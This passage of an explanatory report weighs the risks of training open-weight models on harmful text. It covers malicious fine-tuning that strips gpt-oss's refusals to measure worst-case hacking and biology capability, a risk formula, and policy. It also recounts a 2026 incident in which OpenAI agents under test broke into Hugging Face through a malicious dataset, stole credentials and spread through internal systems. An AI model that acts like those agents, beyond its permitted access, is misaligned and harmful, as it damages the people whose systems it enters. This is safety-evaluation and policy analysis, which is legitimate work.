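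Training on hacking made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, the model solved nothing without hints. It mostly failed for general reasons that more security training did little to fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated the worst case for gpt-oss, because their datasets were small and their tools simple. The study's most important gap for the choice of training data is that they didn't try putting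 back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, which they admit could have raised the scores further.

They made one comparison that bears on that choice. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After both models had been trained to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. The result may be better evidence about halving the text than about removing it, since a model trained on half of a very large body of text can still learn most of the subject. O'Brien's group, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document.

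A developer considering pretraining on harmful text could measure L for a serious attacker directly by running the same kind of attack on two small models, one trained with the harmful text and one without.

Comparing a model only with its rivals can miss a gradual rise in risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could make open models dangerous without any single step looking significant. If each of ten releases were 3% more capable than the one before, the last would be about 34% more capable than the starting point. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. The gpt-oss results are also from 2025 and don't show how dangerous a much more capable open model would be after the same treatment.

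### The defenders' case for dual-use knowledge

Defending computer systems takes much of the same knowledge as attacking them, and an incident in July 2026 is a strong example of why defenders might want that knowledge in an open model. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had been under test.

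Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It first tried leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. With this model, the team reconstructed the attack in hours, where Hugging Face says such work would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company.

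Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle easily. Delangue has an interest in the argument because his company depends on open models. Hugging Face's report is more cautious. It says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

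The incident is stronger evidence for open weights than for training on hacking material. A guardrail around a hosted model stopped the team, and a provider could fix that by giving verified investigators fewer restrictions. Only a model that runs locally would have kept the log private, but that model would not have needed to train on everything about hacking. The log contained the attack commands, and O'Brien's group found that filtered models can use information in the prompt nearly as well as unfiltered ones. The incident doesn't show whether a model with less security training could have done the same job.

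The value of a subject to legitimate users can go into the formula as an extra term. If B is the average benefit they get from having the harmful text in the model, inclusion wins when

p < (G + B) / (G + L)

B could be large for security knowledge. Organisations of every size have systems to defend and often can't share their data, and a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. B is probably much smaller for detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. Far fewer people need it for their work, most of them belong to institutions that a provider can check, and they could use a hosted model or one with a removable module. L is also larger, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update. The benefit to defenders therefore supports keeping a good deal of security text in open models, but doesn't support doing the same for weapons biology.

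### What rules and guidance ask

Official documents cover harmful training data in much less detail than the behavior of finished models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and its exemptions for open-source models don't remove this duty. The summary would help outsiders see where a corpus came from but may not show whether the developer kept abusive text on purpose. The EU's voluntary code of practice, from July 2025, lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure for the most capable models. Neither document prohibits training on forum abuse or virology papers.

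Britain's AI Security Institute covered training-data curation in a 2025 overview of ways to manage the risks of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues list this overview with three similar ones from other groups that also cover data curation. All four survey possible methods, and developers don't have to follow them.

According to Forlini, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got past Fable's protections against hacking. In August, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. A ban would lower p for American developers who complied, but it could not stop people from downloading foreign models elsewhere.

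Developers are largely free to decide what goes into the training corpus, and outsiders have trouble checking the result. Casper and colleagues note that model documentation often leaves out how much data the developer filtered. A company choosing between two open models usually can't find out which was trained on more harmful text, or what either would do with its safeguards removed.
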